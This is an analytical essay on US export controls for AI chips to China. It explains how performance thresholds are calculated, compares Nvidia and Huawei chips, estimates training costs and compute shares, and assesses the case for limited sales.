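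Nvidia lists the H200's speed as 3,958 trillion eight-bit operations a second. That figure assumes "sparsity", meaning that at least two numbers in every group of four are zero and the chip can skip them. The rule counts only dense calculation, with nothing skipped. Nvidia lists the same speed for the H100 and says in a footnote to that chip's data sheet that the speed without sparsity is half as large. The H200 therefore performs 1,979 trillion dense operations a second. This figure already counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, so it equals 2 × MacTOPS, and the TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Anyone who used the advertised speed without halving it would get 31,664 and wrongly conclude that the H200 was too fast to sell under the January 2026 rule.

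Multiplying speed by bit length matters because chips handle shorter numbers faster, so a seller can make progress look quicker by switching to them. Nvidia has claimed a thousandfold gain in AI computing between 2016 and 2024. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that this claim compares the 16-bit speed of an old chip with the sparse four-bit speed of a new one. The two chips have TPPs of about 300 and 40,000, a gain of roughly 130 times.

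### The legal thresholds

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence to go to China. If that were the only test, a designer could split a powerful chip into smaller ones that each fell under the limit, and the buyer could link them together. So BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres.

*NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB*, by EvoKernel Specs, lists the H200's silicon area as 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19. Dividing the silicon into eight equal chips would reduce the TPP of each to 1,979 but leave the density unchanged. Each would still need a licence, because BIS controls any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Ten equal chips would fall below the TPP threshold, at 1,583 each, but the buyer would need ten times as many chips and the links between them.

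The TPP limit is higher for less dense chips. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 avoids the listed controls if its density is below 3.2. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of only about 2.9, because it uses the same large piece of silicon as Nvidia's other Hopper chips with most of the computing capacity disabled. The H20 fell just under both limits, so the government needed the separate licence requirement of April 2025 to stop its export. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

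The January 2026 rule added memory bandwidth to the general policy. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews a chip case by case only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second (GB/s). The H200 reaches about three quarters of each limit. AMD's MI325X reaches roughly 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s, so BIS seems to have set the limits just above it. Applicants must also report a chip's interconnect bandwidth and memory size, but the rule limits neither.

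BIS also described the policy as covering chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. That would keep Nvidia from designing a new chip to fall just under the 21,000 limit, as it had with earlier limits.

### The chips side by side

The table compares Nvidia's main chips with those of Huawei, the leading Chinese designer. The B300 belongs to the Blackwell generation. The US government bars both Blackwell and Rubin chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* (2026).

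| Chip | Release | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory size (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 80 |
| H800 | 2023 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 80 |
| H20 | 2024 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 96 |
| H200 | 2024 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 141 |
| B30A | Never approved | About 28,000 | 4,000 | 144 |
| B300 | 2025 | About 56,000 | 8,000 | 288 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 140,000 to 200,000 | 22,000 | 288 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,032 | 3,200 | 128 |
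| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | About 8,000 | 4,000 | 144 |

The figures for the H100 and H200 come from Nvidia's data sheets, and the H800 has the same calculating speed and memory as the H100. The B300's TPP is based on its ratio to the H200, which Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated, and the B30A's TPP is half the B300's. Rubin's figure is a range because Nvidia announced two four-bit speeds, 35,000 trillion operations a second for training and 50,000 trillion for inference, and the higher one depends partly on compressing data. The Huawei figures are the company's own, and those for the 950DT come from plans it published before the chip existed.

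The table supports two widely cited comparisons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20. The table gives a ratio of 6.7. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) puts the H200 about 32% above the Ascend 910C in processing power and 50% above it in memory bandwidth, matching the table.

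The H200's practical advantage over the 910C is probably larger than the difference in TPP. The 910C has 76% of the H100's TPP, but researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that it delivered only about 60% of the H100's performance, according to McGuire. That would make the H100 about two thirds faster than the 910C, and the H200 is at least as fast as the H100.

McGuire also points out that Huawei's 950 chips have a lower TPP than the 910C, and suggests that Huawei may be struggling to make advanced chips at home. Huawei may instead have given up some computing speed for other qualities. The 950DT reads its memory 25% faster than the 910C and, unlike the 910C, can work directly with the eight-bit numbers that DeepSeek uses in training. It may be the better chip for running models despite its lower TPP.

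### What each kind of limit costs the buyer

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links carrying at least 600 GB/s in and out combined, so slower links were enough to make the A800 and H800 legal to export. The H800 could therefore keep the full calculating speed of the H100, whose links run at 900 GB/s. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed with 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

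The cut in interconnect bandwidth mainly hurts a buyer who trains one model on many chips, and doesn't affect one who runs a small model on a single chip. Engineers can recover part of the loss by having chips calculate while data is travelling, or by keeping the parts of a model that exchange the most data on the same chip. DeepSeek used such techniques on its H800s. In October 2023, BIS removed interconnect bandwidth from the licensing test (National Law Review, 2023), and the H800 then needed a licence because of its TPP.

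Nvidia reduced the H20's calculating speed but kept its memory fast. To generate one word for one user, a chip running a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, reads all 70 gigabytes and performs about 140 billion operations. The H20 can read the model 57 times a second and the H100 only 48 times, so the H20 generates words faster despite having less than a sixth of the H100's calculating speed. The H20 could calculate about 2,100 words a second if memory speed were not a limit, so with one user its calculating units are idle 97% of the time.

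The H100 outperforms the H20 when an operator serves many people at once, because a chip reads the model from memory once per pass but computes separately for each user. The H20 reaches its computing limit at about 37 users and the H100 at nearly 300. In practice, the chip also has to read each user's conversation from memory, so fast memory matters more than this example suggests. Long documents also favour the H100, because a chip can process all the words of a prompt in a few passes, which makes computation the bottleneck. The H20 is therefore good for fast chat with a few users, poor for reading long documents and very poor for training.

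Nvidia makes its newer Blackwell chips by joining two pieces of silicon, and the B30A would have had only one. That would have given it about 1.8 times the H200's TPP, although the H200 reads its memory 20% faster. President Trump declined to allow its sale, and its TPP would also put it over the January 2026 ceiling. Halving a chip creates no bottleneck, since calculation and memory shrink together. A buyer could match a B300 with two B30As, but this would take more servers and more traffic between chips.

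The H200 is limited only by its age. Its computing power, memory and interconnect are in the proportions that American customers wanted in 2024, so a Chinese buyer can use it for training or inference without redesigning anything. Its main disadvantages are that it does less computation per unit of electricity than newer chips and lacks the four-bit arithmetic of Blackwell chips, which makes inference cheaper.

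A limit on only one of a chip's speeds is the easiest to work around because the others have capacity to spare. Developers can also design models to suit the chips they have. Many models now use a "mixture of experts", in which only a small part of the model works on each word, so the chip reads and calculates far less. LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, goes further by storing common patterns of words in a large table and looking them up. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, describes this as moving part of the work from calculation to memory.

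Such substitution takes skilled engineers, often ties a model to particular hardware, and stops helping once the surplus is used up. A developer with H20s can use spare memory bandwidth to serve more users, but not to supply the computing power that a long training run needs.

### How far behind the H200 is

When Trump approved the H200 in December 2025, the best American chip, the B300, had 3.5 times its TPP, 1.7 times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the previous TPP gap, between the B300 and the H20, at 23.6 times, so the decision cut the gap by 85%. The gap would have been the same if Washington had never tightened the October 2022 rule, because the H800, which that rule allowed, had the same TPP as the H200.

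The time lag is harder to state because the H200 was a version of a 2022 chip, the H100, with faster memory. American firms first had the H200's calculating speed when the H100 arrived in autumn 2022, about 38 months before Trump's decision, and its memory bandwidth when the H200 went on sale around mid-2024, about 18 months before. Phillips-Robins and Tan quote the administration's reported plan to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art", which fits the H200's memory but understates the age of its calculating speed.

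By early December 2026, Nvidia's best chip was Rubin, with 9 to 13 times the H200's TPP and 4.6 times its memory bandwidth. The lag had grown to about 50 months in calculation and 30 in memory. These ratios jump each time a new generation appears.

The newest chips' lead over a fixed chip grows fairly steadily over longer periods. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit calculating speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years and their memory bandwidth every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, a fixed chip that starts 3.5 times behind in calculating speed is 5.7 times behind after one year and 9.3 times behind after two. A 1.7-fold gap in memory bandwidth grows to about 2.1-fold after one year and 2.6-fold after two. An old chip therefore stays useful for running models longer than for training them. Rubin improved faster than both trends, and the gap in memory bandwidth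 widened especially fast in 2026.

Rubin is also ahead of what most American companies are using. In his forecast, McGuire assumed that a new chip makes up 20% of Nvidia's production in its first year and 80% in its second. If so, most of the chips Nvidia made in 2026 were still Blackwells, and the gap of 3.5 times better reflects what American buyers received. Phillips-Robins and Tan add that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still use H200s, so the gap between the H200 and the average chip in American data centres must be less than 3.5 times.

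### From one chip to a whole system

TPP ratios can exaggerate the difference users notice. The B300 reaches its score of 56,000 only with four-bit numbers, which the H200 does not support. For 16-bit work, Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend 910Cs are equivalent to 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwell chips, or about three 910Cs per Blackwell chip. Since the H200 has 1.32 times the 910C's TPP, a Blackwell chip is equivalent to 2.2 to 2.4 H200s at that precision. Developers who train with 16-bit numbers therefore face a much smaller gap than the TPP ratio suggests.

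The gap is also smaller when adjusted for price. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the B300 offers 2.6 times as much TPP per dollar as the H200, compared with 3.5 times as much per chip. The per-dollar figure is rough because Nvidia seldom publishes release prices, so they had to piece them together.

A seller's advantage can also be much larger than the performance ratio between individual chips. Nvidia sells the H200 in servers of up to eight chips joined by its fastest links, while it joins 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. Eight H200s have a combined TPP of about 127,000 and 1.1 terabytes of memory. A rack of 72 B300s has a TPP of about 4 million and 21 terabytes of memory. One B300 is 3.5 times as fast as one H200, but the rack is about 32 times as fast as the eight-chip server. This matters for the biggest models, which do not fit on eight H200s, so the chips running them must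 exchange data over the slower network between servers.

Huawei has tried to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs for a combined TPP of 4.6 million, slightly more than that of Nvidia's rack. But it uses more than five times as many chips as the rack, and Huawei can make relatively few of them.

Software and reliability widen the gap further in training. Cunningham compared the Ascend 950DT with the GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in its racks. The GB300 has about twice the memory bandwidth, five times the calculating speed at the same precision and three times the delivered output in inference. In training it delivers eight to ten times as much, because a single slow or failed chip can hold up thousands of others. These are estimates from an engineering model, and they depend partly on Huawei's report that a well-tuned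 training run used about 30% of its chips' theoretical speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's chips also fall short of their listed speeds, which assume a clock rate the chips can hold only briefly.

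## Whether many weaker chips add up to near-frontier compute

A buyer who cannot get faster chips can buy more slow ones. A cluster's usable compute is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the share of time the chips spend on useful work. An export ceiling on speed does not restrict the other two factors. If the buyer can add chips without losing too much useful time, it gets the same compute at a higher price.

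Any cluster runs well below its listed speed because chips spend time waiting for data. For a large training run on Huawei chips, Cunningham assumes that the chips reach 30% of their listed speed, as Huawei reported, and that the run makes progress only 40% to 75% of the time because of failures and restarts. Under these assumptions, the run averages 12% to 22.5% of the listed speed.

American companies have already shown that large numbers of Hopper chips can do frontier work. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters ran mainly on Hoppers, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. In June 2025, xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, and the Hoppers supplied more than 70% of its computing power.

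### What the extra chips cost

The Institute for Progress compared the costs of equally fast H200 and B300 clusters. It measured speed in eight-bit arithmetic, the most common format for training the newest models. A server with eight B300s is 2.25 times as fast as one with eight H200s, so matching it takes 2.25 times as many H200 servers. An H200 server rents for $22.58 and draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, compared with $41.24 and 15.1 kilowatts for a B300 server. Networking costs rise in proportion to the number of chips. Applying these assumptions to the study's breakdown of a typical cluster's costs gives the following result, with the total cost of the B300 cluster set at 100.

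| Cost | B300 cluster | Equally fast H200 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71 | 87 |
| Networking | 19 | 43 |
| Electricity | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 145 |

This agrees with the study's estimate of about 50% extra cost, more than half of which goes on switches and cables. The cost penalty would be much larger if developers learned to train in four-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips don't support. An H200 cluster would then deliver only about a fifth as much training per dollar.

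Cheap electricity offsets little of this. Even free power would lower the cost of the H200 cluster only from 145 to 130. Chinese companies benefit more from having enough power available. *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* (Hausenloy, 2025) quotes an economist who says China added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while American output was flat. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be short of about 49 gigawatts by 2028. An American company with a fixed power supply has a strong reason to replace old chips, because B300s do about 1.5 times as much eight-bit work per kilowatt. A Chinese company with power to spare can keep the old chips running beside the new ones.

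The chips' power demand would be small compared with the capacity of China's grid. At the maximum power given above, 850,000 H200s would draw about 1.1 gigawatts before cooling. Location can still matter. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong would need nearly 0.8 gigawatts, and Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported in its headline that the territory cannot power them.

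Hardware failures are harder to solve by spending more. Suppose that each chip, with its share of the cables and power supplies, fails once every five years, and every failure stops the whole cluster for 20 minutes while it restarts from the last saved copy of the model. A cluster of 2,000 chips would fail about every 22 hours and lose 1.5% of its time. With 8,750 chips it would fail every five hours and lose 6%, and with 59,000 it would fail every 45 minutes and lose nearly a third. The failure rate and restart time are invented, and operators can reduce the loss by saving more often and keeping spare machines ready. But the loss still grows with the number of chips, so replacing each fast chip with many slow ones becomes less efficient as the cluster gets larger.

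Slow links between servers seem to matter less for training. Industry experts told the Institute for Progress that most training does not need large groups of chips joined by Nvidia's fastest links, although clusters of well over 100,000 chips may lose some performance.

### A worked example: Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, estimated that the final training run used 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months at 35% of their listed speed. The two ranges are consistent if the larger cluster ran for the shorter time, since 3,000 chips for 60 days and 2,000 chips for 90 days both come to 180,000 chip-days. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for the older DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek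 disclosed using 2,048.

The conversion to weaker chips needs four assumptions:

- Moonshot used chips with the B300's TPP of about 56,000, so each one equals 3.5 H200s or 23.6 H20s.
- The developer has 90 days.
- A cluster of weaker chips works at 28% of listed speed instead of 35%, which raises the number of chips needed by a quarter.
- Under a harsher penalty it works at 17.5%, which doubles the number. This is near the middle of the range that Cunningham's assumptions imply for Huawei chips, and Nvidia's chips should do better.

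| Efficiency of the weaker chips | H200s needed | H20s needed | Time for 10,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Blackwell | 7,000 | 47,000 | 63 days |
| A fifth lower | 8,750 | 59,000 | 79 days |
| Half as high | 14,000 | 94,000 | 126 days |

ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). With those chips, either company could have trained a model of K3's size in under three months, or in about four months under the harsher penalty. The chips' lower speed would have added some weeks to the training.

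DePue's full uncertainty range is wider, from 1,000 to 8,000 Blackwells. If the true figure was 8,000 for two months, 10,000 H200s would need about seven months, or eleven under the harsher penalty, and the model might be out of date by then.

TPP probably overstates the difficulty of the job, because it rates Blackwell chips at their four-bit speed. As of late 2025, the Institute for Progress knew of no flagship model trained in four-bit arithmetic. In eight-bit arithmetic, the Blackwell versions that DePue identified are about 2.5 times as fast as an H200, and 10,000 H200s would finish in 57 days with the smaller penalty. Cunningham used another method and estimated a job of similar size. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, so he substituted the amount used for another Chinese model and got about 2.4 × 10^25 calculations. Ten thousand H200s working at 28% of their eight-bit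 speed would do that in about 50 days.

The H20 result is less reliable because it uses the same penalties as the H200 result, even though a cluster of 59,000 chips would lose more time to failures and waiting than one of 8,750. The Institute for Progress estimates that Nvidia made about 1.46 million H20s in 2024 and 2025, so China probably has enough of them in total. It is much less certain that any one company has 59,000 in one place and could keep them all working on one model.

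Cunningham's estimates for Huawei's Ascend 950DT give some idea of the penalty for a chip that is weaker still. He calculated that 50,000 of them would need about 49 days for a run like K3's, with a range of 33 to 146, while 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory finish in about five. The Huawei chips would therefore take about ten times as long, although the GB300's listed speed is only five to seven times higher. This implies an extra loss of 1.4 to 2 times from running the weaker chips, which is between the two penalties in the table or equal to the harsher one.

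### Experiments, reinforcement learning and users

Cunningham puts the final training run at one fifth or less of the compute in a whole programme, which also includes trying out designs, training smaller test models and reinforcement learning (training on the model's own successful attempts). At one fifth, a programme like K3's takes 900,000 Blackwell chip-days. About 10,800 H200s could supply that in a year with the smaller penalty, and 17,300 with the harsher one. With the smaller penalty, a company with only 10,000 H200s could therefore develop roughly one such model a year if it used them for nothing else.

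The leading American developers spend far more on this work. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research rather than for training and serving its public models. The think tank also describes a compounding effect, in which more chips lead to better products, more revenue and then more research.

Weaker chips suit much of this work well. In reinforcement learning, separate copies of the model can generate answers on separate groups of chips. Experiments are also easy to divide up. These jobs don't require tens of thousands of chips to run in sync, so a second cluster of H200s adds nearly as much as the first, and a developer can split the work among chips from several manufacturers. For these jobs, the limit is the total number of chips the developer can get.

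Serving users also depends on the total number of chips, but the size of the model matters more. Nvidia has marketed a Blackwell system as 30 times better at inference than the H200. The Institute for Progress divided that figure by 2 because Nvidia used four-bit arithmetic only on the Blackwells, by 3.5 because the test depended on fast links among more than eight chips, and by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper, which left an advantage of 1.7 times.

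The adjustment for links assumes that H200s can be joined into larger groups, but the product that did this appears to be off the market. Industry experts told the Institute for Progress that without it, serving a large mixture-of-experts model at normal commercial speed would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much on H200s. K3 is such a model, and its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, more than an eight-chip H200 server can hold.

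The newest systems are also pulling ahead faster in "agentic" inference, in which a model works through long chains of steps on a task. Capacity for this work grew 4.6 times in a year, while eight-bit calculating speed grew 2.6 times, according to *AI chips*, a collection by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. A stock of H200s bought for serving users would quickly fall further behind the newest systems if most of the demand moved to agents.

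Demand is large even for DeepSeek, which earns a small fraction of what OpenAI does. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's paid services handle 3 to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, not counting its free chat service, and that its reported 16,000 Huawei chips could plausibly handle this load and much of its reinforcement learning. Hausenloy argued in 2025 that H20 sales mattered mainly because they would let China serve far more users and run more agents, even if they did not help it build better models.

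### How many chips the sales could add

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the most chips that the January 2026 rule would allow China to buy. They started from about two million H200s sold worldwide and assumed that American customers had bought 85% of them, or 1.7 million. The rule caps sales to China at half the American total, which would be 850,000. Adding AMD's MI325X brings the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. If Washington also approved every other chip that the rule newly allows, including the H100, that total would be 2.3 million.

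They estimate China's own production for 2026 at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, so the permitted imports would be more than twice as large. This estimate is the average of two forecasts. One expected 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, equivalent by TPP to roughly 230,000 H200s. The other expected 600,000 910Cs plus 100,000 of a newer chip, equivalent to roughly 560,000 H200s. The permitted imports would exceed even the higher forecast.

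McGuire considered a scenario well beyond that ceiling, in which Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He calculated these as about 9% and 3% of the compute Nvidia would produce in those years. The first three million would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Four companies splitting them evenly would each get 750,000, nearly three times what was then the largest data centre in the world.

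In his middle estimate, Huawei's 2026 output is about 2% of Nvidia's, which implies a gap of 50 to 1 if no chips are exported. If China received three million H200s, it would have the equivalent of about 11% of Nvidia's output and everyone else would have 91%, a ratio of roughly 8 to 1. "Everyone else" includes Europe and the Gulf as well as the United States, so the American lead over China would be somewhat smaller.

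The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026. The range comes almost entirely from whether compute is measured in eight-bit or four-bit calculations. Blackwell chips do three times as many calculations in four bits as in eight, and the study assumed that about 70% of American compute could benefit. That multiplies the American total by 2.4 (0.7 × 3 + 0.3), which raises the ratio from 21 to about 50.

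The same study projected that unlimited H200 sales would reduce the American advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how much China bought and whether American companies used four-bit arithmetic. At the low end, Chinese demand is very high and the factories have no spare capacity, so making H200s for China means making fewer Blackwells for Americans. The high end is close to the 8 to 1 that McGuire's forecast implies, and his unit, TPP, also gives Blackwells full credit for four-bit speed.

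The CNAS number is a legal ceiling, and the other two are guesses about what China would buy without restrictions. Actual sales have been lower than all three. HeadTopics' *About 600,000 Nvidia H200 AI chips stored in Hong Kong* relays press reports that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, and that it wanted companies to use them for training and to prefer Chinese chips for inference.

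### How much compute each country has

Estimates of China's present share range from 5% to about 13%, mostly because they count different things. Several measure compute in H100-equivalents, the amount that one H100 provides. An H200 also counts as one because it calculates at the same speed.

| Source | What it counts | China's share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* | Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% |
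| Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* | Chips that ended up in China since 2022, including those made there | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* | Chips that Chinese companies own, smuggle or rent abroad | About an eighth |

Smuggling and remote access can account for most of the gap between the lowest and highest figures. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, and five per cent of that is one million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought another 660,000 into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's own total for China is 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. In April 2026 it estimated that remote access made up more than a third of China's compute. That is about a million H100-equivalents, which covers nearly all of the remaining difference.

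The estimated Chinese share of compute also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data and gets about 11% because it measures compute in gigawatts of electricity. Chinese companies' chips use more power per calculation, so their share looks twice as large in gigawatts as it does in computing capacity.

Epoch's count by location gives the United States 72% of the AI compute the world has received since 2022 and China 10%. The American share of new compute was 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that reported the data. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) also reports that China received 18% of the chips by number. China's average chip has therefore been about half as powerful as the world average, which shows the effect of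 the per-chip limit.

ChinaTalk's more recent *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that by November 2026 remote access supplied about a fifth of China's compute and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which is more than all the H200s that Washington's rule would allow and ten times the roughly 120,000 that Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales in its latest quarter could represent.

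### The volume at which the limit stops mattering

Limiting the speed of chips but not the number sold raises the cost of compute without capping it. For the H200, the added cost is about 50% for training in eight-bit arithmetic, which a determined buyer or a government subsidy can cover. How many chips a buyer needs to offset the speed limit depends on what the buyer is trying to match.

About 10,000 H200s are enough for one developer to do a run the size of K3's, and at least two Chinese companies had that many by August. The largest American runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of the newest chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Matching 100,000 B300s would take 350,000 H200s by TPP, or about 440,000 with the smaller penalty, which is half of everything the rule would allow China. At this scale, the quantity limits protect the American lead more than the H200's lower speed does.

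The national balance involves larger volumes. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the stock tripled that year, as Epoch AI estimates, then 2025 added about 13 million. Sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so 2026 should add about 33 million. The table below allocates 78% of that to the United States and 10% to China, its average share since 2022, then adds H200s to China's total. It assumes no H200 replaces a Chinese chip or delays an American order.

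| H200s sold to China in 2026 | New American compute compared with China's |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8 times |
| 850,000 | 6.2 times |
| 3 million | 4.1 times |
| 10 million | 1.9 times |

Sales at the legal ceiling would reduce the American lead in compute by about a fifth, and sales of three million chips would nearly halve it. The per-chip limit would have almost no effect on the balance of compute between the two countries only if sales reached around ten million, more than twice the number of AI chips of all kinds that Nvidia made in 2025.

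*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute is worth a lead of about 13 months, or half that once Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. If each halving of the ratio shortens the lead by the same amount of time, three million H200s would shorten the American lead by about three months, or a month and a half after that adjustment. This conversion is loose because the estimate is for training compute, while the table covers all compute.

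A fixed number of chips also matters less each year. If world sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, 850,000 H200s would be 2.6% of the new compute in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Egan and Sanders make the same point about the rule but add that the harm returns if Washington later applies the same formula to Blackwells.

Chips too weak to need a licence face no such ceiling. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards, at a combined list price above $35 billion, according to the report carried by HeadTopics. If Nvidia can sell the card without a licence, the card's TPP must be below 4,800, so three million would add at most the equivalent of about 900,000 H200s. That is roughly as much compute as all the chips the January rule was expected to allow. The cards may work poorly together on a large training run, but they could run many smaller jobs.

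## The argument that limited sales keep the rival dependent and behind

Supporters of selling China weaker chips base their case on what Chinese buyers would do without them, and rarely claim that the chips are useless to those buyers. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the return of the H20 by calling it only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. He said the United States should "keep one step ahead of what they can build", so that Chinese companies go on buying American chips. His remarks appear in The Hill's *Selling US-made AI chips to China sacrifices America's global standing*, an opinion article by a critic of the sales. Jensen Huang made a broader claim in April 2026, when he told a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler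 made a similar argument for the H200 rule, saying that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. If Washington refuses to sell, Chinese companies will soon buy equivalent chips at home.
2. American chips take the place of Chinese chips and do not merely add to them.
3. Buyers stay tied to Nvidia's software, so their dependence lasts and Washington can use it.
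4. The revenue helps to pay for the next generation of American chips.
5. The chip on sale is far enough behind the best one that selling it costs little.

The argument depends mostly on its claims about Chinese production. If Chinese factories cannot supply equivalent chips, refusing to sell leaves China with less compute. To justify sales, the revenue and China's reliance on the seller's software would then have to be worth more than keeping that compute from China.

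### Whether Chinese factories could soon replace American chips

Brookings argued in *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) that denying China American chips would push it to develop its own more effectively. It proposed selling China highly capable chips, though not the most capable ones. Lutnick went further and said that the Chinese were "more than capable of building their own".

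The best historical evidence for this view is Huawei's recovery from earlier restrictions. TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 chip in 2019. After American restrictions forced Huawei to move production to mainland China, it took about two years to produce the slightly better 910B, according to *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025). The paper comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants most of the chip controls lifted.

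However, some of that recovery relied on silicon made in Taiwan. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon inside a finished chip) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Nobody has published how many 910Bs and 910Cs used dies from Chinese factories, but he thinks nearly all 910Bs and 910Cs may have used TSMC's.

It is also hard to show that the controls caused China's spending. According to ITIF, Beijing created chip investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47.5 billion) in 2024. The first two came before the October 2022 rule, so the controls did not start the spending. They may have sped it up, since fund size grew by about 8% a year between the first and second funds and about 11% a year between the second and third. But Beijing created the largest fund in the year Nvidia began selling the H20,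 so a legal supply of American chips did not persuade it to hold back.

The premise has become more plausible over the past year with respect to the speed of a single chip. In December 2025 McGuire pointed out that Huawei planned nothing better than the H200 until the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027. In September 2026 Huawei split the 960 into two chips and moved the first, the 960DT, forward to the first quarter of 2027, according to Inc. Russia. Peddie noted in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) that some of the new chips' specifications still lack a data sheet, and Huawei admitted at the event where it announced the change that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

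The problem with the premise is quantity. The table converts estimates of Chinese output into H200 equivalents by total processing performance (TPP), treating all chips made in 2025 as 910Cs. McGuire collected the 2025 estimates and made two of the three for 2026. The other 2026 estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

| Year and source | Chips | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
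| 2025, US Commerce Department | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis | 200,000 to 300,000 | 150,000 to 230,000 |
| 2025, people familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000 to 400,000 | 230,000 to 300,000 |
| 2026, CNAS, average of two forecasts | 300,000 to 700,000 | 390,000 |
| 2026, McGuire's middle assumption | 1 million | 630,000 |
| 2026, McGuire's aggressive assumption | 2 million | 1.3 million |

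Washington approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese buyers in about six months, which is more than a full year of Chinese output in every row of the table but the last. The table also overstates Huawei's performance, because DeepSeek's engineers got less performance from the 910C than its TPP implies. Other Chinese designers add little. Cambricon, one of the larger ones, hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, but if those ran at the speed of its best chip in late 2025, they would equal only about 75,000 H200s.

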